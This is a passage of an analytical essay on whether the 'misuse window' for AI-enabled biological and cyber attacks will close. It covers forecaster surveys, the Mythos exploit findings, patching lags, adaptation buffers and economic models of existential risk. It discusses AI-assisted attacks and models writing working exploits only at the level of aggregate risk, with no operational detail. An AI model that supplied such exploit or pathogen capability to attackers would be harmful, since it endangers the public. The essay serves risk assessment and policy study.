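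Righetti's results resemble the surveys', but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. He was one of the researchers on the trial and co-wrote the full paper on the institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), so he and his colleagues are likely to share assumptions.

### Did forecasters in 2022 expect a rise and fall?

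Each of these estimates covers a single year or an unspecified one, so none shows whether the hazard will come back down. An older set of forecasts covers several dates. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. They estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also estimated the chance for non-engineered pathogens.

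The tournament ended the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the questions concerned engineered pathogens whether or not AI had helped anyone make them. The forecasts are therefore history rather than estimates of the current risk from AI misuse. Clancy converted the median answers into annual risks:

| Pandemic killing over 1% of humanity | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
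| Engineered, experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered, experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The experts' figures for engineered pathogens closely resemble a misuse window. The annual risk they estimate nearly doubles, then drops to a seventh of its peak, and about two-thirds of the risk up to 2100 comes between 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' figures rise by half and then barely fall.

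But the experts' figures for other pathogens also rise and fall, and AI-assisted attackers cannot be the reason. Perhaps the experts expected better medicine to make all pandemics rarer after 2050, which would also help to close a misuse window. Or perhaps they raised their estimates too little when the period grew from 28 years to 78. People often make this mistake when a deadline moves further away, and it makes the annual risk appear to decline even if they expect no decline.

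Clancy regards the pattern as weak evidence because most of the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the medians, and only 14 biosecurity experts took part. He still treats the tournament as the best source available, partly because superforecasters and experts debated each other for months. The questions about engineered pathogens benefited less from these debates. The organisers worried about spreading dangerous information, so they asked these questions only in a separate survey at the beginning and end of the tournament.

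The 2022 and 2025 panels are also hard to reconcile. In 2022, experts put the annual risk of an engineered pandemic that killed 80 million people at 0.18% for the rest of the decade. In 2025, a different group of experts put the annual risk of any epidemic of human origin that killed 100,000 people at 0.3%. If both estimates were right, more than half of such epidemics would kill 80 million people, which hardly anyone believes. The choice of panel can evidently affect the risk estimate as much as an 800-fold difference in the death toll.

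### From mass death to extinction

Experts and superforecasters disagree more as the event becomes more extreme. The experts put the annual risk of an engineered pandemic that kills 1% of humanity between 2030 and 2050 about six times as high as the superforecasters did. Clancy also used the tournament to estimate the average person's added chance of dying each year from advanced biotechnology, and the experts' figure is about 20 times the superforecasters'. The experts' estimate of the annual risk of human extinction is 140 times as high, at 0.02286% compared with 0.00016%. Clancy's paper also gives 0.00385% for the experts, but only 0.02286% fits the 140-fold gap.

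Both groups thought extinction much less likely than mass death. The experts put the annual risk of extinction at about a fifteenth of their estimate for 2030 to 2050 of the risk of a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity, and the superforecasters put it at less than one three-hundredth of theirs. Most of the risk in a biological misuse window is therefore of a global catastrophe short of extinction, and only a small part counts towards the time of perils. Even the experts' higher estimate of extinction risk, 0.023% a year, is about an eighth of the annual risk implied by Ord's estimate of one in six this century from all sources.

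The table below converts the main estimates into total risks, on the assumption that each annual figure stays constant for the whole window.

| Source and event | Annual risk | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: over 100,000 deaths, baseline | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| The same, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 7.3% | 14.0% | 26.1% |
| Parry and colleagues: at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage, after the trial | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
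| Righetti: epidemic from a lone attacker, baseline | 0.15% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with substantial help from AI | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| Clancy, experts: over 1% of humanity, 2030–2050 rate | 0.35% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| The same, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Clancy, experts: extinction | 0.023% | 0.11% | 0.23% | 0.46% |
| The same, superforecasters | 0.00016% | 0.0008% | 0.0016% | 0.0032% |

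### The attacks that already happen

AI-assisted cyberattacks are common enough to observe directly. In a blog post on 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in them since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers had combined software that security teams use to test their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One such attack reportedly compromised the European Commission in October.

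The agents work quickly, cheaply and continuously, but the NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly every case. It is therefore clearer that AI has increased the number of attacks than that it has increased the damage any one attack can do. We also can't derive a rate for the cumulative risk formula from the NCSC's phrase, and the incidents it describes are far less severe than the mass deaths in the forecasts above.

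The record is still relevant to biological misuse because it shows how quickly attackers adopt AI once it becomes cheap and useful, though the same may not happen with pathogens. Few people have anything to gain from an epidemic, whereas a criminal can make money from thousands of small intrusions and try again after each failure.

It also shows that official knowledge can lag behind events. Earlier in November, the NCSC's chief executive warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials could see AI finding more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks back to September.

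For biology, the closest equivalent is a handful of warning signs. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which the company blocked scientists who were using its Claude chatbot for research with possible dangerous applications. Five blocked cases are very weak evidence about the rate of attempted attacks, because such research can have legitimate purposes and nobody knows how many cases other companies missed. But these users were scientists, whereas the trial tested novices. If AI helps trained people more than novices, the trial could have missed much of the added risk.

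### How good are the forecasters?

People who think a danger is negligible seldom make a career of studying it, so a panel of biosecurity experts probably leans towards alarm. The institute recruited some of its 2025 experts at workshops on AI and biosecurity and from specialist think tanks. Such selection could explain why experts were so much more worried than superforecasters in 2022, but so could their expertise, if the danger is as great as the experts believe.

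The laboratory trial was a rare chance to check forecasts against a real result. The virologists were the least accurate. Their median prediction was that 40% of the AI group would finish, compared with the superforecasters' 16% and the actual 5.2%. They also expected 30% of the internet group to finish, so much of their error came from overestimating what beginners could do rather than how much AI would help them. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. The 15 forecasters who were most accurate about the trial put the annual risk of a major outbreak at 0.18% beforehand and 0.10% afterwards, roughly half the figures for the whole sample.

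That is some reason to prefer the lower estimates, but selection cannot explain everything. In the 2025 survey, the superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', and both groups expected AI to match top virologists much later than it did. That mistake makes their risk estimates too low for a given year. The forecasters also expected too much practical benefit from the models of mid-2025, which makes their estimates too high for a given level of AI ability.

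Righetti cites a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts gave a 50% chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years, which implies an annual hazard of about 13%. Such an attack may kill very few people, as the past biological attacks that Leigh cites did. A forecast without a death threshold is therefore almost useless for judging whether forecasters exaggerate the risk of catastrophe.

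### What quiet years show

How much a run of years without a catastrophe should lower an estimate of the hazard depends on how high the estimate was. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that, without an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. He meant explosions through war, accident or madness, not tests, and none happened in those ten years.

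If we read "certainly" as a 95% chance, Snow's prediction implies a hazard of about 26% a year and only a 5% chance of ten quiet years. Someone who in 1960 thought it equally likely that Snow was right and that the true hazard was 1% a year should, by 1970, have put the chance that he was right at about 5%. His defenders could reply that the prediction was conditional, and that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did agree in 1963 to ban most nuclear tests. Even so, a decade was long enough to discredit the claim that the hazard had been that high throughout.

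If a misuse window of ten or twenty years passed without a catastrophe, we would still have little idea how dangerous it had been. Ten years without a catastrophe roughly halve the odds that the annual hazard is 7% rather than zero, but they reduce the odds of a 1.5% hazard by only 14% and of a 0.5% hazard by 5%. Halving the odds would take 46 years for a 1.5% hazard and 138 years for a 0.5% hazard.

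The time since AI matched top virologists is much shorter. Someone who thought in April 2025 that the annual hazard was equally likely to be 1.5% or 0.3% should now, after 20 months without such an epidemic, put the chance of the higher figure at about 49.5%. Even this small change assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard has been rising with each new generation of models, the absence of an epidemic while o3 was in use is weak evidence about the hazard from its successors. An attack might also take many months to prepare, so the first quiet year after a dangerous ability appears is weaker evidence of a low hazard than later quiet years.

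The risk of human extinction is also harder to estimate from the historical record, because anyone alive to examine the record will find that humanity has survived, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from past survival. The problem hardly arises for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, because billions would be left to record it.

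## Why might the misuse window close, and why might it stay open?

The case that the misuse window will close is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders can use AI to find and permanently fix flaws in software. It is weaker in biology, because a new pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to distribute a vaccine. In both fields, the main reason for doubt is that AI keeps improving, so a new capability may have opened another window by the time defences close the first.

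### Software flaws can run out

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's tests. In one, which left out some of the Firefox browser's usual protections, Mythos turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

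Carlini and colleagues nevertheless expect defence to dominate in the long run, although they warn that "the transitional period will be fraught". They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, security specialists worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did. But fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool, and the OSS-Fuzz project runs them on important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues think developers will eventually use language models defensively too, to remove flaws before they release new code.

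The comparison is imperfect, since fuzzers only find crashes, while Mythos can also write the attack. But language models should help defenders more than fuzzers did in one respect, because they can search almost any program with little preparation. Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that fuzzers take so much labour to set up that they have tested only a small part of the code in many critical projects.

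Chauvin argues that this could make the search for flaws benefit defenders instead of attackers. When each side finds only a few of a program's flaws, they mostly find different ones, so attackers can still use theirs. That changes if defenders find nearly all the flaws, because few are then left for attackers to use.

A simple calculation shows why the danger might rise before it falls. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws, the two sides search independently, and defenders immediately fix whatever they find. If each side finds 5% of the flaws, attackers find 50. Defenders will have fixed two or three of those, leaving about 48 usable. If each side finds half, attackers have 250 usable flaws. The number returns to 48 only when each side finds 95%, and it drops to about ten when each finds 99%. So better tools help attackers at first and defenders later, even if both sides always have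 the same ones.

Defenders will do better than this if they get the tools first, or if both sides use the same model and so find the same flaws. Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos and earlier methods together found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the programs Anthropic examined, and that no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did. If he is right, defenders are past the worst point in the calculation, but attackers would still have about 188 usable flaws once each side has found 75% of the flaws, roughly four times as many as at the start.

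### Fixes are slower than discoveries

The calculation assumes that defenders fix flaws at once, which they don't. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their post, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97 of those flaws, or 6%, according to company figures quoted by Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security news.

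The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compared the 97 fixes with more than 10,000 suspected flaws, but developers can fix only the flaws they have been told about. Many developers had also had only a few weeks to respond, and Anthropic's process allows up to 135 days before it publishes the details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number of fixes suspicious and criticised the company for withholding the details needed to explain it. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck concluded that AI is extremely useful for finding flaws, but that Anthropic's published data contain many discrepancies. The record so far therefore supports the claim that AI finds flaws quickly, but it is poor evidence of how long they take to fix.

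Large companies seem to be fixing software flaws faster. In its May update, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times the usual number of fixes, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Volunteers who maintain open-source software in their spare time may not be able to keep up.

A software fix protects nobody until people install it. Until then, it helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos could turn this public information into a working attack without human help. One complicated attack took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas such work has traditionally taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

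Attackers have so far not used most known software flaws. Chauvin notes that researchers rated about 4,000 newly published flaws as critical in 2025, while the US government's cybersecurity agency added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers had used. He attributes most of this 17-fold gap to attackers' lack of time. If AI gives them that time, attacks could increase greatly even if no one finds another flaw.

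Some equipment may never get a fix. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan distinguish between systems that are easy to update, such as phones, browsers and major internet services, and those that are hard or impossible to update, such as industrial machinery and many household devices. They expect AI to favour defence "eventually, probably", especially for systems that are easy to update, but think there may be a few years of constant hacking first. They recommend keeping the other systems behind strict, regularly updated firewalls. A firewall makes a flaw harder to reach but doesn't remove it, so the misuse window would close less securely for these systems.

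Early access to Mythos may have widened the difference. Schneier and David Lie write in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, many of them suppliers of widely used software. Makers of medical devices and industrial control systems, and regional banks with their own specialised software, mostly had to wait. Schneier and Lie expect Mythos on its own to perform worse on such unfamiliar software, but an attacker who knows the field could make up for that.

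Eight months after the announcement, there is little sign that defenders are gaining an advantage. The NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks this autumn fits that. In November, *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) described a weekend when Greg Davison took calls from companies under attack and the specialist firms he rang for help had no capacity left.

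Lojo (2026), in *AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027*, warns that software flaws could be found faster than they are fixed that year. Galina Antova, who runs the security start-up Kai, agrees that attackers have the advantage now, but told Alspach (2026), in *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months*, that defenders could gain a lasting advantage within 12 to 18 months if organisations invest enough. Antova sells defensive software, so her forecast deserves somewhat less weight. Both forecasts could be right, because defenders could fall further behind in 2027 and still gain the advantage by 2028.

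### How long defenders have to prepare

Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between the leading models gaining a capability and that capability spreading widely. The buffer ends because copying the capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium each year, and the uranium needs less enrichment. Inspectors could start by watching a few large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

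Estimates of the buffer's length depend on what counts as general spread. Toner's estimate of a couple of years is for when the capability can run on a laptop. But an attacker who can rent computers needs only a capable model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones at no more than a few months.

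The buffer may be even shorter for some abilities. Schneier and Lie report that a security company, Aisle, reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models soon after the announcement. That doesn't prove those models could have made the discoveries, since a flaw is easier to find once someone has described it. But attackers don't have to wait for a public equivalent if they can buy illegally resold access to better models, as some did this autumn. A few months is long enough to update most phones and browsers, but far too short to replace the control systems in a power grid.

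Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer: developers can delay the public release of dangerous capabilities, or researchers can predict those capabilities earlier so that preparation starts before they arrive. In 2025, she judged that such early warning already existed for models that help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to providing meaningful help. In a laboratory trial that summer, AI users did no better than internet users at finishing the core tasks, which suggests that society had more time than the warning implied.

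A long buffer is of little use if nobody acts during it, and governments have not made full use of this one. Amodei noted in January 2026 that US federal law still did not require companies that sell custom DNA to check orders for pathogen sequences. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Checking orders is among the simplest defences available, and the need for it has been clear for years.

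### Why biology is harder to defend

The best evidence that biological defences will catch up is how science has responded to past threats. Clancy cites a study of 107 disease categories, which found that in 2008 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, spent more on diseases that caused more death in the United States, although no official policy required this. From 1980 to 2010, most of the agency's institutes kept roughly the same position in its budget. The major exception was the institute for infectious diseases, which received large increases in the 1980s, in response to AIDS, and again in the 2000s, when the government feared bioterrorism.

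Covid-19 brought an even stronger response. Clancy reports that in 2020 researchers began more clinical trials for Covid than the pattern for other diseases would predict from its potential death toll. About 5% of scientific papers published after May 2020 were about the disease. He infers that if an engineered pandemic occurred and humanity survived, research would shift towards defence very quickly. The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected the annual risk of engineered pandemics to fall in the second half of the century.

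This evidence shows that money and attention follow a threat, but not how much they reduce the danger. AIDS and Covid drew extra research only after people had begun to die, and a society that waits for a first engineered pandemic will respond too late to prevent that catastrophe. The bioterrorism funding is a better precedent because it came largely in anticipation of attacks. But it also paid for more people to learn to work with dangerous pathogens, and Amodei cites Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. In the terms of Sotos's model, research on defence can raise the number of people able to attack.

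Amodei fears that pathogens will spread faster than people can organise a response. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows about 180-fold in a month, so a vaccine that arrives a month earlier can keep a local emergency from becoming a global one. He supports work on early detection, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air. He thinks future technology might shift the balance towards defence, but until then he would rely mainly on preventing attacks.

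Software fixes are easier to distribute than vaccines. Once a company has written a fix, it can send it to a billion phones at very little cost, and the flaw is gone from every phone that installs it. With a vaccine, manufacturers have to produce each dose, and health workers then have to persuade people to take it. An attacker may also be able to change the pathogen so that the vaccine no longer works. A good enough vaccine would not stop people attempting attacks, but it could keep an outbreak below 100,000 deaths, which would reduce the annual hazard as most of the forecasts in the previous section define it.

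Biology does give defenders one advantage, because someone who wants to start an epidemic has to obtain materials and equipment and do difficult practical work, whereas a hacker needs only a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, both of which work whether or not the attacker uses AI. These measures could close the biological window even if treatment never became fast enough to contain an attack.

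### A series of windows

Each of these arguments concerns the defences against a particular capability. Amodei expects AI to keep lowering the barrier to destruction on a larger and larger scale unless society takes countermeasures. If he is right, the misuse window might consist of many shorter, overlapping windows.

The danger can persist even if every defence eventually succeeds, because new capabilities may arrive before the defences against earlier ones are complete. Suppose that each new capability adds 1% to the annual hazard of a catastrophe for five years, after which defences remove the danger completely. If a new capability arrives every two years, then once the pattern is under way, two or three windows are open at any time and the annual hazard averages 2.5%. Over 40 years, *H*, the sum of the annual hazards, is 1.0, and the cumulative risk is about 63%, compared with 4.9% for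 a single window.

More generally, the average hazard is the amount each capability adds, times the number of years it lasts, divided by the number of years between arrivals. The table shows how changing one of these affects the example.

| Change to the example | Average annual hazard | Risk over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.5% | 63% |
| A new capability every year | 5% | 86% |
| A new capability every four years | 1.25% | 39% |
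| Defences take two years instead of five | 1% | 33% |
| Half as many people can use each capability | 1.25% | 39% |
| After ten years, a general defence removes 90% of the hazard | 2.5%, then 0.25% | 28% |

Cybersecurity already offers something like such a series. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic's researchers wrote that their best model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was no longer true of Mythos, though Carlini and colleagues say it wasn't specifically trained to exploit flaws. Its skill at attacking came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone, which developers will keep pursuing for other reasons.

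AI agents are getting better at breaking into live networks and working their way through them, and Chauvin expects this ability to matter for longer than their ability to find software flaws and write attacks on them. Small organisations with weak defences used to be fairly safe because criminals had more profitable uses for their time, but cheap agents remove that protection. The supply of software flaws may eventually run out, but Chauvin thinks network intrusions could remain a serious problem for a long time. For example, an agent can write a convincing email to an employee, and no software fix will stop every employee from believing it.

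The example probably overstates the danger in two ways. First, it assumes that every new capability adds as much risk as the last, but someone who already has one way to kill a million people gains little from a second. If the main limit is the number of people willing to attack, later capabilities will add less risk. Second, the 1% is close to Righetti's estimate for lone biological attackers with substantial help from AI, and there is no evidence that such a dangerous capability will arrive every two years. Most new hacking skills will cause financial losses and disrupt services without killing nearly as many people.

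Each window could also add less risk than the one before. If each added half as much to *H* as the previous one, the total over all time would be 0.10, and the cumulative risk would never exceed 9.5%. Chauvin's view of old software flaws fits this pattern. If every generation of models found three-quarters of the remaining flaws, about 6% would be left after two generations and less than 2% after three. But flaws will keep declining this way only if developers also check new code before they release it, since otherwise they will keep adding flaws for the next model to find.

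General-purpose defences are the most promising way to break the pattern, because they work against capabilities that nobody has yet foreseen. The Effective Altruism Forum post *You don’t understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that if everyone could readily get vaccines and treatments, an attacker would struggle to cause a pandemic however easily they could make a pathogen. Toner suggests antiviral drugs that work against many viruses and a universal influenza vaccine. In software, Schneier and Raghavan recommend giving each component only the access it needs, which limits the damage from a break-in whatever flaw the attacker used. However, these defences are slow to build, and in the example a general defence that takes ten years to arrive leaves a 22% risk over those ten years.

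Slowing the arrival of new capabilities would also help, but many developers would have to hold back at once. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that controlling which systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows. The remaining option is to limit the number of capable attackers, for instance by training models to refuse dangerous requests and restricting who can use the strongest ones. Such measures can delay the spread of a capability by months, but Toner thinks that trying to enforce them indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls and would still fail.

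### Whether ordinary defences are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI misuse needs a special response. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity or the internet, which change society over decades and leave people in control. They think the main defences against misuse should be outside the models. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so a model will either refuse many legitimate requests or help many criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training already exist, and they protect people whether or not the model helps.

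On this view, it is doubtful that a distinct misuse window exists. Attackers and defenders have been adopting each other's tools for decades, and AI continues that contest with no particular date when the danger begins or ends. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years anyone has been able to download automated tools that find some kinds of flaws better than any human. Defenders benefited more from these tools, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems.

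Their account of that history still allows for a window. They concede that the early internet completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect the transition to AI to be rough and to pose real risks for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Such a transition is a temporary period of raised danger, even if it resembles earlier ones and ordinary measures can end it.

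Narayanan and Kapoor's broader theory gives a reason to expect this period to be long. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly because doing so means changing habits, rules and equipment. As they acknowledge, an attacker can skip that process, while a hospital that wants to defend itself has to go through it. The slower organisations are to adopt AI, the longer criminals will have the advantage over them. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the US government is good at the patient coordination their approach needs.

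The precedents from computer security are less reassuring for biology. Computer worms and early hackers did billions of dollars of damage, but companies recovered, studied each attack and improved their defences before the next one. This kind of learning requires many failures that society can bear, and an epidemic that kills millions of people is too harmful a way to find out which defences work.

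## Why might existential risk as a whole fall?

The time of perils can end only if existential risk from every source falls, not just the risk from AI misuse. The best-developed argument for such a fall that doesn't depend on AI is that richer societies will give up more for safety. This argument shows that risk could fall, but it assumes far better policy than governments have delivered so far, and in its illustrative calculations the fall takes centuries. AI might end the danger sooner, but only if people build it safely and nobody uses it to impose a permanent tyranny.

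Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that anyone who predicts a fall needs to justify the prediction. People who think today's risk is very high usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Later technologies will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising. His opponents can answer that a permanent rise needs explaining too, because existential risk was low for nearly all of human history and its recent rise doesn't show that it will stay high.

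### Growing wiser

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had outgrown its wisdom. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single agent that is still young and could acquire "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. Humanity as a whole might become more patient through better institutions even if the average person did not. Bostrom suggests that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices fade and people get used to thinking about global risks.

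Thorstad replies that none of them explains how greater wisdom would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude. He takes unity as an example. A country with 5% of the world's people that cares only about its own citizens counts one-twentieth of the benefit of preventing human extinction. If it joined a world government that cared about everyone, the benefit it counted would rise twentyfold, or less than sevenfold if it had 15% of the world's people. Risk would have to fall 2,000-fold to go from 20% a century to 0.01%, one of the levels Thorstad considers for a safe future.

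Thorstad says that many nations have at least 5% of the world's population, but only India and China do. The United States has about 4%, so its factor is about 25, and for a small country the factor can be in the hundreds. Caring 20 times as much about a risk doesn't make it 20 times smaller, though. If risk is inversely proportional to spending on safety, a government that weighs the cost against the benefit will multiply its spending by the square root of 20, or about 4.5, and a 20% risk will fall only to about 4.5%.

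Thorstad's calculation counts how unity would make governments care about more people, but leaves out the danger that would disappear along with rivalry between nations. Nations build nuclear weapons and secret biological programmes largely because they fear each other, and a united humanity would have much less reason to build them. This is a reason to think that unity would help a great deal, but it doesn't make unity more likely.

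Thorstad is similarly doubtful about patience. Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations or convened citizens' assemblies to represent them, and such reforms have increased attention to climate change. But voters may well reject a government much more patient than they are. He allows that several virtues together might be enough. If unity reduced risk twentyfold and patience reduced it tenfold, and the effects multiplied, the total reduction would be 200-fold, though nobody has yet made a detailed case for numbers like these.

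### Richer societies can afford more safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model gives a reason for risk to fall even if people never become wiser. In the original version, from 2020, some workers produce ordinary goods and others produce safety. If *C* is consumption, *S* is the output of the safety sector and *k* is a constant, the hazard is

*h* = *k* × *C*<sup>ε</sup> / *S*<sup>β</sup>

A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β%.

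As a society gets richer, one more car or holiday adds less to people's lives, while a catastrophe would destroy lives that have become better. A society that allocates its resources well will therefore move workers and research from consumption to safety. The hazard rises at first and then falls towards zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed that pollution follows it as countries develop. But Aschenbrenner found that nothing can avert an eventual catastrophe if risk grows too strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish too rapidly.

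Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time-of-perils hypothesis, but he has three objections. First, the people most worried about existential risk mainly fear bioterrorism and AI, and these dangers grow with technology rather than consumption. Second, moving workers into safety may do little without new technology, which can itself be dangerous. For example, stopping a large asteroid would require deflection technology, but Ord opposes research on it because someone could also use it to direct an asteroid at Earth. Third, the result assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, but Thorstad expects society to spend too little on safety.

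The later version, which Aschenbrenner wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, changes the hazard equation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write *A* for the level of technology, which sets the most that society could consume, and *x* for the share of that maximum it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous but profitable activities. The hazard is now

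*h* = *k* × *A*<sup>α</sup> × *x*<sup>β</sup>

where α and β are positive and β is larger than both α and 1. New technology makes the world more dangerous unless society responds by lowering *x*. In their illustration α is 1 and β is 2. The table shows what happens if technology doubles in a society that had been consuming as much as it could.

| Society's response | Consumption | Annual hazard |
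|---|---|---|
| Consume all of the gain | 2 times as high | 2 times as high |
| Keep the hazard where it was | 1.41 times as high | Unchanged |
| Keep consumption where it was | Unchanged | Half as high |

This society can become 41% richer with no increase in hazard, or stay equally rich and halve the hazard. While it is poor, its best policy is to consume the whole gain and accept a rising hazard. Once it is rich enough, it starts giving up some consumption for safety, and the hazard falls.

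This answers Thorstad's objection that technology drives the risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model withstands his criticism of the old one. The curve can also hold if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. But his point about dangerous safety technology still matters, because the model assumes the worst case away. It requires β to be larger than α, which means society can always make itself safer by devoting all its new capacity to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this assumption because otherwise humanity could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. That is a good reason to study the hopeful case, but it isn't evidence that the case is true.

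### How far and how fast wealth would reduce the risk

Whether risk falls far enough depends on how quickly the benefit of further consumption declines, which the model represents with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount. If γ is 1.5, a typical estimate in macroeconomics, each doubling adds about 29% less than the one before, and there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly, in proportion to 1/*t*, and below 1 it levels off above zero.

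The simulation starts in 1949, with γ at 1.5 and technology growing by 2% a year. It puts the present hazard at about 0.1% a year, rising to a peak of about 0.18% around the middle of this century. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe of its own making from now on.

Under the model's long-run formula, the hazard in this simulation falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve and more than a thousand to fall by a factor of 100. More than nine-tenths of the remaining *H*, the sum of the annual hazards, comes after the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of their numbers to make the illustration clear, so this is not a forecast. But it shows that risk can follow a Kuznets curve and still fall much too slowly for the short time of perils that Thorstad's opponents need. Growth of 20% a year, which some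 people expect from advanced AI, would cut the halving time to about 17 years, but it would also make the hazard rise faster before the peak.

A century after the simulated society starts giving up consumption for safety, it consumes only about 30% of what it could. Ord estimated that around 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true sacrifice is much larger, since regulation also costs money and many safety measures have several purposes, but it is still far smaller than the simulated society's.

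Leigh's Giblin lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), gives the economic reasons for this underspending. A country that makes extinction less likely protects every other country too, so each government has an incentive to let others pay. Future generations would benefit most but can't vote or buy insurance. Companies also profit from making a technology more capable, while much of the benefit of making it safe goes to their rivals and the public. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones's estimate that spending over 8% of GDP a year on AI's existential risk could be justified even if people cared only about themselves. Governments therefore seem to spend too little even by the standards of people alive today, so a lack of concern for the distant future can't be the whole explanation.

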